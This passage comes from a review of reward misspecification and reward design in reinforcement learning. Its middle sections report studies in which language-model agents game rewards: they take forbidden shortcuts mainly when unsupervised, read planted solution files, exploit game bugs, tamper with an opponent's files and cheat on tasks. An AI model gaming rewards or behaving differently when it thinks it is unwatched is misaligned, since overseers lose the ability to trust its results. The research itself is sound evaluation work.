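Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could spot the bad policies without access to the true reward, by comparing each policy's choices with those of a trusted policy of moderate quality. They tried three versions of the program on 74 policies in five tasks. Each version did poorly on at least one task, with less than a 60 per cent chance of giving a bad policy a higher warning score than a good one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

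The study is now a historical baseline, because its networks were tiny by current standards (one of the trusted policies had a single hidden layer of four units) and none was a language model. Five out of nine is not a failure rate for rewards in general, since the researchers designed all nine to be wrong. They also chose the true rewards. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, even after counting savings on emergency visits. Pan and colleagues scored this as a failure from the viewpoint of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, though many doctors would prefer the proxy.

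### Small worlds with a hidden score

The gridworlds that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, each at most 10 by 10 cells, allow a similar comparison with far fewer resources. In several, the agent receives 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures how well it does what the designers want.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) includes a world where a box blocks the way to the goal, and gives the scores for the two main routes. An agent that pushes the box straight down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, earns 45 visible points but only 35 hidden ones. An agent that takes a longer route and pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both. The visible reward therefore favours the irreversible push by 2 points, even though its hidden score is 8 points lower.

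Another world reproduces the CoastRunners problem. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. Over 100 steps, a boat that moves back and forth across one arrow earns $50 \times 3 - 100 = 50$ points, the same as a boat that circles the track. The hidden score counts clockwise progress, so moving back and forth adds nothing to it.

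A third world has a shortcut and a supervisor, who is present in half of the episodes, chosen at random. The agent loses 30 points for taking the shortcut if the supervisor is present, and none otherwise. The hidden score deducts the 30 points either way, because the designers want the agent to behave the same whether or not the supervisor is there.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms in these worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score. This was expected, because the algorithms never received the hidden score and so could not learn about it. The worlds are more useful as a minimum test for new methods, since a method that fails on a 10-by-10 grid is unlikely to be safe anywhere important. Passing is much weaker evidence of safety, because the designers wrote each hidden score for one particular world.

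### Language models in the gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models. The prompts showed the grid and listed the possible moves but did not mention the goal or the reward. In the supervisor world, all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible score of 28 and a hidden score of 13. A gap of about 15 is expected, because the hidden score deducts an extra 30 points in half of the episodes.

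Other results are harder to interpret because some accidents earn the same hidden score as safe behaviour. One world contains a tile that may shut the agent down and a button that disables the shutdown, and the designers want the agent to leave the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 hidden points, close to the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

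On the boat track, a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9 hidden points and −20 visible ones. With so little visible reward, the model can hardly have been exploiting it, though Çağatan and Zhao describe the result as an exploit. When they told the model to complete laps, its hidden score rose to 22, which implies that much of the problem was that it had not been told the task. They reply that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without any instructions, which suggests that a capable enough model can infer the task from the grid.

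The training experiments are firmer evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The algorithm sampled four attempts from the same starting point and reinforced those that did better than the group. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both measures, with no comparable gap. After training, the 7-billion and 14-billion models scored about 22 visible points on the boat track and almost no hidden ones. In the supervisor world, two of three runs with the 7-billion model reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden points, and the 14-billion model reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden points. The 14-billion runs in these two worlds stopped before training had settled because the budget ran out.

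The last pair of figures implies that the largest model had learned to respond to the supervisor. If it had taken the shortcut every time, it would have lost 30 points in half its episodes and could not have averaged more than about 34. To average 40, it must usually have gone the long way round when the supervisor was present and taken the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration. They think the models settle on a strategy that earns reward before trying the safe one. They tried crediting individual steps instead of whole attempts, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own past moves, and adding a bonus for varied output. None of these closed the gap, and a larger bonus made the output incoherent.

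Exploration can't be the whole explanation. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more visible reward, and on the boat track, moving back and forth earns as much as completing laps. Even if a model had tried every route, the reward would not favor the one the designers wanted. All four attempted fixes changed how the model learned and left the reward as it was.

### Planting a loophole

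Nobody can write a complete hidden score for a language model doing open-ended work on a computer. Experimenters can instead plant a particular loophole and record whether the model uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with 21 games from the TextArena collection. In the resulting Hack-Verifiable TextArena, the player also has access to a simulated file system.

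In the 13 single-player games, which include Wordle and Sudoku, a file contains the solution. Five of these games also have a bug in their rules that a player can find by reading the source code. In Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the bug lets a player put a larger disk on top of a smaller one. In the eight two-player games, a player can find a file containing the opponent's instructions, or write to a file that the opponent sees on every turn. The software flags each of these hacks automatically, so the result doesn't depend on a person or another language model reading the transcript.

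Roth and colleagues ran 12 models through each game five times, with three consecutive games per run, and measured the share of runs containing at least one hack. The share averaged 17.2 per cent across models, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also differed greatly between the four hacks.

| Model | Read the solution (%) | Used the bug (%) | Read the opponent's instructions (%) | Wrote to the opponent (%) |
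|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 |
| Average of all 12 models | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 |

Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. Across the 12 models, the correlation between how often a model reads the solution and how often it uses the bug is about 0.01. Part of this may be noise, since each bug rate is based on only 25 runs, five for each of five games. But chance is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of runs and the solution in only 10 per cent.

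Most of the models studied in more detail hacked more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Forbidding hacking in the prompt reduced it but did not stop it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less. When models played ten Wordle games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

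When a model uses a planted loophole, it can also be unclear whether the model interpreted its instructions as allowing this. The prompts included an instruction to follow the rules of the game but none about reading other files, so a model that opened the solution while exploring the files was counted as hacking. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they argue that repeated hacks are hard to attribute to chance and point out that some models restated the rules in their reasoning before breaking them.

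In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the ambiguity by setting tasks in which common sense calls for independent work, such as a job interview. Most of the tasks contained a clue leading to somebody else's answer. Opening the answer counted as cheating, but finding the clue did not. Overall cheating rates for the nine agents they tested in September 2026 ranged from 11 per cent (Claude Opus 5.5) to 78 per cent (Grok 4.7). Rates again varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, cheated in every episode of menial computation but in none of the software engineering tasks.

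The measured rate also depends on choices unrelated to the model. Phan and colleagues ran Muse Spark 1.3 with its developer's own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and then with a general-purpose one. Its average rate rose from 42 to 97 per cent. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the prompt sharply reduced cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found hacking in 57 per cent of runs, as judged by two language models. Averaging that figure with the 17 per cent from TextArena would be meaningless because the tasks, models and judges differ.

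Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. This seriously limits the use of such tests to check a reward, because the designer of a new reward, unlike the experimenter, does not know where the loophole is.

### Testing models after training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested already trained models in eight settings. In one, the model works in customer service and should send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The score is how much more often it leaves out the link for rude customers than for friendly ones. In another, the model has to record sales on the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by including an invalid sale. In two others, the model gets a programming problem in which one test expects a wrong answer, so only an incorrect program can pass every test.

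Some researchers distinguish specification gaming by finished models from reward hacking during training because developers ultimately want models to behave as intended when people use them. A flawed training reward may well cause the later behaviour, but outsiders can observe only the finished product for most leading models, not the training.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all the leading models they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To look for a cause, the researchers compared four pairs of models with publicly available weights. In each pair, the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases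 of 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged over the pairs, the increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

This is good evidence that something about reasoning training encourages gaming, and the larger rise in coding is consistent with much of the training being on code. But the results don't show that the models learned to cheat from faulty rewards. The earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also say they can't separate the effect of exploits that training rewarded from the effect of a general style of reasoning.

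Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. Every model gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of the six. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any level of reasoning effort.

Instructions reduced gaming here too. In the data-entry setting, where one task file was empty, telling models to skip tasks they couldn't do brought the rate below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, which fell to 7 per cent. Telling models to avoid the particular exploit under study reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect instructions to help less in ordinary use, where nobody can list all the exploits in advance.

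### Revisions that nobody counts

These studies examine when systems exploit a fault, and they usually end before anyone repairs it. Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards and measured the damage, but did not go on to fix them. In Hack-Verifiable TextArena, the experimenters could close a loophole by deleting the file they had planted. A test of a finished model may show that its training went wrong, but not which reward was at fault or how many versions the developers had tried.

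Osei's study includes both a misspecified reward and an attempt to repair it. A simulated cleaning robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor counted both as clean. Trained on the sensor's reading alone, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, along with 20 demonstrations of carrying dirt to the bin. The new policy never used the rug and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt.

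Osei also mentions an earlier version of the repair that failed. The program had stored the demonstrations in the same memory as the robot's own experience, which eventually replaced them, and the robot's true performance fell back towards its original level. Finding the fault took another round of training and diagnosis, even though the penalty wasn't the cause. Researchers rarely mention such attempts in published studies, and even Osei doesn't say how many other versions came before the one that worked, or how long they took.

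## How do people correct a reward, and how often do they succeed?

Most practitioners correct a reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people at two large companies and two American universities who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92 per cent) had refined their latest reward this way. Knox found that all eight autonomous driving research teams that described their process had also used trial and error.

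The designer writes a reward, trains a policy on it, watches what the policy does, works out what is wrong, revises the reward and trains again. Each pass through this loop is one round of correction, and the designer can miss a fault or introduce a new one at any step.

### Where the loop goes wrong

In the survey, which allowed several answers, 15 of the 24 respondents had started from a reward that somebody else had written, and 15 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn. Only 10 had started by specifying a performance objective for the task. Reusing a reward saves work, but its original designer may have adjusted it to suit a different algorithm or environment.

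The trained policy depends on the reward, but also on the designer's other choices, such as the algorithm, the discount factor and the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the program's estimates), and on chance. A poor policy therefore does not always mean that the reward is faulty, as the NetHack example showed.

To judge the result, 18 respondents watched the agent after training and 15 plotted a performance metric. Watching reveals only the faults that appear in the situations the designer sees. Six respondents plotted the return from the reward they were revising, which is a poor guide on its own because it rises when an agent exploits a faulty reward. Each revision also changes the return's scale, so the designer can't compare one version with the next.

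Diagnosis is even harder, because different faults produce the same symptom. When the agent's performance leveled off too low, thirteen respondents had changed the reward to help it learn, and eleven had changed the algorithm or its settings. Seven had caught the agent using a loophole in the reward and closed it. A designer who responds to a plateau by adding shaping to a correct reward may well create a loophole that turns up a few rounds later.

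A revision that helps in one situation can do harm in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a study in which people used sliders to tune rewards for several grid worlds. Tuning one reward for all the worlds together took longer and gave worse results than tuning a separate reward for each world and letting a program combine them. Some of the improvement in results came from the program's inference method, which also improved the jointly tuned rewards. But the designers themselves also spent less time tuning, which suggests that much of the effort in revision goes into keeping old situations working while fixing a new one.

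Retraining has all the uncertainties of the first training run and requires further labour and computing time. A designer who changes the reward and the learning rate together can't tell from the new policy which change mattered. Designers also have no clear sign of when to stop. Booth and colleagues found that experts typically kept editing after they had written a reward that encoded the task correctly.

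### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people go through this loop to find out how often it succeeds, using a world small enough to check every answer. They adapted the Hungry Thirsty world from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). As in the first section, food and water are in two corners of a grid, and the task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. An episode lasts 200 steps, and walls block some of the moves. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with a probability of 10 per cent at each step. To do well, the agent has to eat until thirst stops it, walk to the water, drink and walk back.

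The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so participants had to choose just four numbers, one for each combination. They could have copied the task metric by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent was fed and 0 whenever it was hungry, and every available algorithm could have learned from that reward.

Each session lasted an hour. Participants thought aloud as they worked in a programming notebook, where they chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The notebook plotted the task metric and the return during training and showed where on the grid the agent spent its time. Participants could also replay a trained agent. They had to train at least three agents and submit their best configuration after 55 minutes. On average they tried 4.1 different rewards, and 97 per cent of them used shaping although the task did not require it.

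Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward using value iteration, a planning method that is nearly exact in a world this small, so bad luck in training could not make a reward look wrong. They called a reward valid for a layout if its best policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy under the task metric did.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water farthest apart |
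|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 by 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The researchers moved to the smaller grid after seeing the first 12 participants struggle. The experts were asked to write a reward that worked in every layout, and slightly more than half of them failed to do so.

Part of the gap between the two columns comes from how the notebook placed the food and water. It drew new corners for them each time a participant trained an agent, and only 4 of the 12 possible arrangements put them in opposite corners. Someone who trained a reward once had a one-in-three chance of seeing it in one of those layouts, so anyone who relied on watching the agent could easily miss the fault.

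### Why the agent keeps drinking

One participant, P25, explained the reward while choosing it. P25 gave the maximum of 1 to being fed and not thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, the worst. P25 also thought it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, so being hungry but not thirsty got a higher reward than being fed but thirsty. The table compares P25's reward with the task metric and with the reward of another participant, P23.

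| State of the agent | Task metric | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under P25's reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this is always hungry and never thirsty, so it collects a reward of 0.3 at every step.

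Suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller grid, and the agent makes a lucky trip. It walks nine steps without becoming thirsty and earns $9 \times 0.3 = 2.7$. It eats ten times, the average number of meals before thirst returns, and earns about 10. It then walks back hungry and thirsty, which costs 9, and earns 0.3 for the drink. The total is

$$2.7 + 10 - 9 + 0.3 = 4.0$$

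over 29 steps. Had it stayed at the water for those 29 steps, it would have earned $29 \times 0.3 = 8.7$. Most trips are also worse than this one, because the chance of reaching the food without becoming thirsty is only $0.9^9$, or about 39 per cent. Once the failed trips are included, going out to eat earns less than nothing on average.

The difference in reward between the two plans depends heavily on how far the food is from the water. When they are three steps apart, both plans earn almost the same, about 0.3 points per step. A designer who saw the agent in a layout like that might have judged the reward nearly right.

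Changing the reward for being hungry from 0.3 to 0 doesn't fix the behaviour in the nine-step layout. Staying at the water then earns nothing, but a trip to the food still loses points on average because of the penalty for walking back thirsty. To make trips worthwhile, P25 would have had to lower the reward for being hungry below about −0.3 or reduce the penalty. Someone working by trial and error could make a sensible correction, retrain, see the same behaviour and wrongly conclude that the algorithm was at fault. Another participant, P5, did notice the penalty problem and remarked that the agent would expect to be punished on its way back to the water.

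Singh and colleagues had already found that the useful range is narrow. They tried 3,240 rewards in the original version of the world and measured how much each agent ate. Some penalty for thirst helped the agents learn, but the best size was only 0.04, the difference between the reward for being hungry but not thirsty and the reward for being both. In P25's reward that difference is 1.3, more than thirty times as large. Some of the 3,240 rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the best one did, and the agent ate less as a result.

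P25's way of thinking was common. Booth and colleagues analysed what the experts said during the sessions and found that 83 per cent weighed how good each state was by itself. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate over time or how often the agent would visit a state. The researchers consider this habit of judging states in isolation the main cause of the invalid rewards, since small rewards can add up, as they did in the three-step example.

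But judging states one at a time doesn't always lead to an invalid reward. Since 83 per cent of the experts did it and 53 per cent submitted an invalid reward, at least 30 per cent did it and still submitted a valid one. Knowing that rewards accumulate doesn't always prevent the mistake either. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's submitted reward gives 0.5 for that state, and it is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners but not when they are farthest apart. To spot this, P23 would have had to work out how the rewards compare over a long walk, which is hard to do in one's head.

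### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A reward can encode the task correctly and still be a poor choice for training, because it may work only with the algorithm and settings that the designer used while tuning it. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. Let $M(r, D)$ be the average task metric achieved by agents trained with reward $r$ under settings $D$, and let $D_1$ be the settings used for tuning. Reward $r_1$ is overfitted if there is another reward $r_2$ for which

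$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad\text{but}\quad M(r_1, D_{\text{all}}) < M(r_2, D_{\text{all}})$$

where $D_{\text{all}}$ covers the wider range of algorithms, settings and environments in which somebody might use the reward.

To test how common this is, Booth and colleagues took 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, after discarding some that clearly rewarded the agent for staying at the water. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. They then ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed over all of training.

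A second experiment compared four algorithms: Q-learning; DDQN, which estimates the same quantities with a neural network; and PPO and A2C, which also train a network to choose actions directly. These took longer to run, so the researchers used only 107 rewards, all written by the experts and valid in the easier layouts.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs of rewards that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

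| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
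| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.04 means that 52 per cent of reward pairs have the same order in both settings, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

In one case, the reward was 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty and −1 in every other state. In 1,000 repeat runs with a discount factor of 0.99, agents trained on this reward were fed for an average of about 6 of the 200 steps in each episode. With a discount factor of 0.8, the average was about 47 steps.

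The rankings differ partly because the discount factor changes which policy is best, as it did in the CoastRunners example. But the rankings for the two learning rates were almost as unrelated, even though the learning rate cannot change the best policy.

Chance may also explain part of the disagreement, because rankings based on ten runs per reward are quite noisy. Booth and colleagues picked out the reward whose results differed most between DDQN and A2C. Agents trained with it had averaged 46 fed steps per episode under DDQN and almost none under A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3, so the difference was still large, but the original runs had exaggerated it.

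The reward that came first with a discount factor of 0.99 also did better in other settings than these correlations might suggest. It gave 0.5 when the agent was fed and −0.05 when it was hungry, regardless of thirst. This is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 at each step, so it ranks policies as the metric does. In 1,000 repeat runs, it matched the reward that came first with a discount factor of 0.5 and beat the one that came first with 0.8. It did worse when the learning rate changed. With a rate of 0.25, its agents were fed for about 27 steps per episode, compared with 38 for the best reward at that rate. With both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 expert rewards was the task metric itself. Even in this world, staying close to the metric was a good way to avoid overfitting, although almost none of the experts did so.

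Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. The researchers trained new agents on every reward each expert had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. They counted an expert as having overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, an earlier reward beat the submitted one by at least 4 fed steps per episode. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68 per cent) had overfitted. Participant P20, for example, had tried a reward that gave about 28 fed steps per episode with DDQN, but submitted one that gave 0.2.

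This test is looser than the definition of overfitting. An expert who tried four rewards had nine chances to count as overfitting, because any of the three discarded rewards could beat the submitted one with any of three algorithms. The test also left out the expert's own algorithm and settings, so it doesn't show that the submitted reward was better under those conditions. Some of the 15 may have submitted the worse reward. By a stricter measure, which averaged performance over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 experts (46 per cent) overfitted.

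Booth and colleagues offered a $10 bonus to the participants with the ten best agents, each trained with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so participants had little reason to design a reward that also worked with other algorithms. Many real projects have similar incentives, since a team usually needs a reward that works with the system it has. But a reward designed for one algorithm can cause problems when the team upgrades its algorithm or someone else reuses the reward.

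Overfitting also makes research results harder to trust. If a team tunes a reward until its new algorithm does well, then compares that algorithm with an older one on the same reward, the new algorithm may win because of the tuning. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to specify the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn. Researchers would compare algorithms on the first and could adjust the second freely.

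*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) found some evidence of the same dependence outside Hungry Thirsty, in Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. The best weight for the distance term in the reward depended strongly on the learning algorithm's settings. The weights for velocity depended on them less, and the weight for tilting hardly at all. So a designer who changes the algorithm may have to retune only some of the terms, though it is hard to know beforehand which ones.

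### How far the results carry

The 47 per cent success rate comes from short sessions in one toy environment. Participants counted as experts if they had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. All but one were students, including seven undergraduates. Experienced engineers with weeks to spend might do better. But rewards for real tasks usually need more than four numbers, and few designers have a notebook that plots the true measure of success after every episode.

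A smaller study suggests that time pressure while writing rewards is not the only difficulty. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gave 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, mostly written by Booth's participants, and asked which would train the better agent. The practitioners could watch 12 example runs ranked from best to worst. They chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and more than half did no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 93 per cent when they also saw a score for how well each reward's ranking of the runs matched the given one. The runs already contained the information they needed, but they found it hard to work out by hand how each reward would rank them.

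Hungry Thirsty also has a task metric that everyone knows. Booth and colleagues point out that in many projects, specifying such a metric is itself a problem. Without one, they could not have counted the invalid rewards, and the participants could have judged their rewards only by the agent's behaviour.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, studied how people adjust a reward in Lunar Lander. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees chose eight reward weights to suit another person's preferences, which they inferred from 15 pairs of video clips marked with the landing that person preferred. Five participants saw only the clips and the return their current weights gave each one. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20 per cent of attempts. The other six also saw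 an agreement score. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts.

The 20 per cent average came from very uneven results. Its standard error was also 20 percentage points, which with five participants is possible only if one reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. One more participant succeeding or failing would have moved the average by about 20 points, so the study can't give a reliable success rate for unaided designers. It also didn't test how well people correct a reward after watching a policy fail, because Muslimani and colleagues kept the sessions short by training no agents until the participants had finished.

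## What does each round of correction cost in labour and compute?

The training that Muslimani and colleagues postponed often takes more resources than any other part of a round of correction. No published study seems to measure all the person-hours and computing time that go into one reward function between its first draft and the version in use. Researchers have measured only parts of this total, by counting the rewards that designers tried, the tuning runs, or the hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training.

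The gap partly reflects what researchers choose to study. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that most published research concerns how to train an agent on a given reward. Writing the reward and checking the result tend to be done informally. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), some people jokingly call the whole loop "graduate student descent". Few graduate students are likely to record the hours they spend on a reward function.

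### A simple cost model

Suppose a designer goes through $N$ rounds, spends $h$ hours on each at an hourly wage $w$, and trains $m$ policies per round at a cost of $c$ each. The total cost is

$$C = N\,(hw + mc)$$

This formula is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. The hardest term to predict is $N$. Suppose the reward has to work in several environments, and each revision has a 0.9 probability of working in any one of them, independently of the others. A revision then works in all of 10 environments with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the designer should expect about 3 rounds. With 30 environments, the probability falls to 0.04 and the expected number of rounds rises to about 24.

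The table adds invented prices. The designer works 3 hours per round at $100 an hour and trains three policies in each environment at $5 per policy.

| Environments | Chance that a revision works in all of them | Expected rounds | Cost per round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.1 | $315 | $350 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.9 | $450 | $1,290 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 23.6 | $750 | $17,690 |

Going from 10 environments to 30 multiplies the cost by almost 14, mostly because of the extra rounds.

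Several of these assumptions are unrealistic. A fault in the reward usually affects several environments. If the reward lacks a penalty for lava, the agent will probably misbehave wherever there is lava, so a revision that works in nine similar environments is likely to work in the tenth. The model also assumes that the designer learns nothing from the last failure and that each revision could break everything that already worked. If the designer could instead keep each success, about 3 of the 30 environments would still need work after the first round and 0.3 after the second, and the job would take 2.3 rounds on average. Writing a separate reward for each environment comes close to keeping each success, which may be part of why it saved time in the study with sliders.

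The true cost can also be higher than the model's estimate. The figure of 0.9 is a guess, and small changes to it greatly change the result. With 30 environments, a probability of 0.95 gives about 5 rounds and a probability of 0.8 gives about 800. Designers also miss faults. When they do, they stop too early, and the mistake adds costs after the agent is in use. The formula also leaves out waiting time. If each training run takes two months, 3 rounds take half a year, regardless of wages.

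The closest thing to a measurement of labour comes from experts working in the Hungry Thirsty environment, who tried an average of 4.1 reward functions in an hour-long session. The environment has only four reward values and agents train in minutes, so the figure is of little use for estimating the labour a robot would require.

### More requirements, fewer working rewards

A single environment can also need many rounds if the agent has to meet several requirements at once. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) tested how quickly the difficulty grows. An agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena like one a game studio might use, while meeting up to three added requirements: look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time, and have energy left 99 per cent of the time.

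The reward paid for progress towards the goal and for reaching it, and subtracted a penalty on every step when the agent broke a requirement:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - w_1 C_1(s,a) - w_2 C_2(s,a) - w_3 C_3(s,a)$$

Each $C_k$ is 1 if the agent breaks requirement $k$ on that step and 0 otherwise. The designer has to choose weights $w_k$ that are high enough to keep the agent from ignoring the requirements but low enough that it doesn't neglect the goal. Roy tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

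| Requirements | Combinations tried | Combinations that met every requirement and navigated well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

With the marker alone, all seven weights met the requirement, because looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal. Lava often lies in the way, so the penalty for it competes with the main task. The two combinations of weights that worked were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. The search with three requirements used more than a billion training steps and produced no satisfactory agent.

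Good weights may still exist. Seven values over a hundredfold range leave wide gaps, and each combination seems to have had only one training run, so a good one could have failed by chance. Real designers also wouldn't search blindly, and Roy accepts that expert knowledge or a better search method can reduce the burden. But for any task, the grid grows quickly as requirements are added, and five requirements with seven values each would take 16,807 runs.

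*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (2023) compares its method, HERON, with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next reward weights to try. HERON trains a reward model from the designer's ranking of the reward factors by importance. In a traffic-light task, Bayesian optimisation found good policies but needed 5 to 15 times as many tuning iterations as HERON. Training with HERON was 25 per cent slower on average. If an iteration is one training run, HERON would therefore need between a twelfth and a quarter of the computing time that Bayesian optimisation needs. This estimate covers only one task and does not include the designer's hours.

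### Stating requirements as constraints

Roy's alternative is to let the designer state how often the agent may break each requirement, and leave the weights to the training program. Let $f_k(\pi)$ be the share of steps on which policy $\pi$ breaks requirement $k$, and let $d_k$ be the most that the designer will accept, such as 0.01 for lava. In simplified notation, training then looks for the policy that solves

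$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_k(\pi) \le d_k \text{ for every } k$$

The program turns this into a reward with penalties, but adjusts the penalties as it goes:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \left( f_k(\pi) - d_k \right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda_k$ acts as the weight $w_k$. If the agent is in lava on 6 per cent of steps and the limit is 1 per cent, the multiplier for lava rises in proportion to the excess of 0.05. Once the agent is below the limit, the multiplier falls and the main task regains some influence. One training run can therefore pass through many weight settings, whereas a grid search would need a separate run for each.

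A designer can also choose the limit $d_k$ more easily than the penalty $w_k$. A limit such as "in lava at most 1 per cent of the time" is clear on its own, but a penalty of 2 can only be interpreted relative to the rest of the reward.

When Roy imposed the requirements one at a time, the agent met each and still learned to navigate. With five at once (the original three, a speed limit and a limit on time spent off the ground), it met all five but failed the main task entirely. It had settled on a trivial behaviour, and almost any change to that behaviour would have broken a requirement. Roy fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes. Agents trained this way for 10 million steps met the other five requirements and reached the goal. They learned faster when the multiplier for the sixth requirement also increased the weight on the ordinary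 reward for progress.

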